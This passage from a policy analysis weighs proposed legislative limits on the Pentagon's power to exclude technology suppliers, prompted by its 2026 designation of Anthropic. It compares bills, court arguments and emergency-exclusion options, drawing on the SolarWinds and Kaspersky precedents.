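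| Proposal | Status | Would it have changed the 2026 outcome? | Would it protect the developer with too few safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 812 limits on Section 3252 | Senate committee text; House section with the same title | Only for one of the two designations | Yes, under Section 3252 |
| Similar limits on Section 4713 | Not part of Section 812 | Probably | Yes |
| Definition of risk limited to covert or deceptive acts | Judge Henderson's dissent; rehearing petition pending in late November | Yes | Yes, if the developer was open about its model |
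| Fewer standard clauses for commercial products | Section 803 of the House bill | Not the designations; perhaps the "any lawful use" terms | Yes, but it would also obstruct safety clauses |
| More competition among AI vendors | Sections 1637 and 1646 of the Senate bill | Probably not | Yes, a little |
| Rules on human oversight of force | Section 1653 of the Senate bill | Perhaps, by settling one of the two disputed limits | No, because they govern the military's own conduct |

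Section 812 would have stopped the Section 3252 designation on several grounds. The Pentagon based its case on Anthropic's contract terms and on what a future update might contain, so officials would have struggled to certify that a foreign entity had acted. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum also plainly used the designation as a negotiating tool.

The government successfully argued in the D.C. Circuit that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Under Section 812, that argument would have counted against the government, because it would come close to an admission that the Pentagon had used the designation in a contract dispute.

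The Pentagon invoked both statutes on the same day, but Section 812 amends only the narrower one. Hegseth could have signed the Section 4713 determination alone and kept Claude out of a much wider range of products than the narrower statute covers. A future secretary would have strong reason to do the same, so the reform, as passed by the committee, would mostly move the problem to Section 4713.

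Congress could extend some of the limits to Section 4713. Requiring a foreign culprit would defeat part of that statute's purpose, because it applies to risks from "any person", including criminals and disloyal employees. The ban on using a designation in contract disputes and the rule on notice to Congress would be easy to add. Neither would stop an administration from buying the AI it prefers, since officials could write the safeguards they wanted into the product requirements or choose another developer if they disliked one developer's limits.

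Officials can evade a ban on political motives by hiding them. A more careful secretary could avoid insults, wait a few weeks and order a memo about the risks of black box models. The ban would then depend on someone willing to question the memo's stated reasons, and the appeals court gave little weight to Hegseth's language even when it was public. A definition of risk limited to covert or deceptive acts would be harder to evade, because the government would have to show what the company had hidden. CCIA, the technology trade association, warned that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about which conduct counts as a risk, so a narrower definition would help them as well as the company under threat.

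The ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic needs a different remedy. Hegseth had no authority to impose it, so a new law denying him that authority would add little. Contractors needed an official statement of what they could still do, but Section 4713 does not require one. Congress could require agencies to post the exact scope of each exclusion and withdraw any public statement that claims a broader scope. That would have helped Anthropic's partners in March.

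Another option would be to resolve such disputes before anyone seeks a designation. Section 862 of the House bill would create an ombudsman and expert mediation for intellectual property disputes with the Pentagon, a plan the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports. A similar service for disputes over limits on use would suit a case in which the two sides were still exchanging draft language on March 4, but it would not help if officials wanted a public fight.

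A law that only barred agencies from excluding a vendor over its AI safeguards would have protected Anthropic, but not a company excluded for lacking safeguards. Some supporters of safeguards would accept that, and could argue that a developer that refuses to block help with weapons deserves no protection. But the government can already decline to buy from such a developer, and if its model endangers the public, a safety law covering all its customers would do more than excluding it from federal work. A one-sided law would also be an obvious target for repeal when the other side won an election.

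### The risk of slowing action against real sabotage

Tighter checks could also delay action against a real attack. Suppose the Pentagon discovers that a hostile intelligence service has planted code in a supplier's software. Under Section 812, the secretary would have to try a milder measure first, obtain a legal opinion and wait for the inspector general, who would have no deadline. If he kept the matter secret, he might also have to give the supplier 30 days, which could alert the attacker. The military would bear any harm from the delay, while a wrongly excluded company can at least seek relief later.

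The objection is weaker than it looks, because the government can disconnect a product without excluding its maker. In December 2020, CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, learned that hackers had compromised software from SolarWinds, an American company. It gave civilian agencies less than a day to disconnect the affected products. It did not need to exclude SolarWinds, which was itself a victim. The Pentagon has similar control over its own networks. An exclusion mainly affects who may win or share in future contracts, and that can usually wait a few weeks.

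Past exclusions also moved at this slower pace. Kaspersky had about two months to respond to the DHS directive, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. If a product is safe enough to use for six more months, the government has time to hear from its maker.

Still, parts of Section 812 go too far. Requiring the secretary to try milder measures first makes little sense against a supplier caught planting a backdoor. Requiring certification that a foreign entity "has carried out" hostile acts could also block a preventive exclusion. Officials acted against Kaspersky because of what Russia could force the company to do, without proving that it had done anything wrong. The word "concerning" might cover such a case, but it might also cover too many others.

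An emergency power with an end date would answer most of this objection. Section 4713 already allows late notice in urgent cases, but it sets no deadline for considering the company's response. Congress could let an urgent exclusion start at once and lapse after 60 days unless the agency had considered that response and decided again. For the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic, the deadline would have fallen in early May, about a month before the Pentagon answered the company's request to rescind it.
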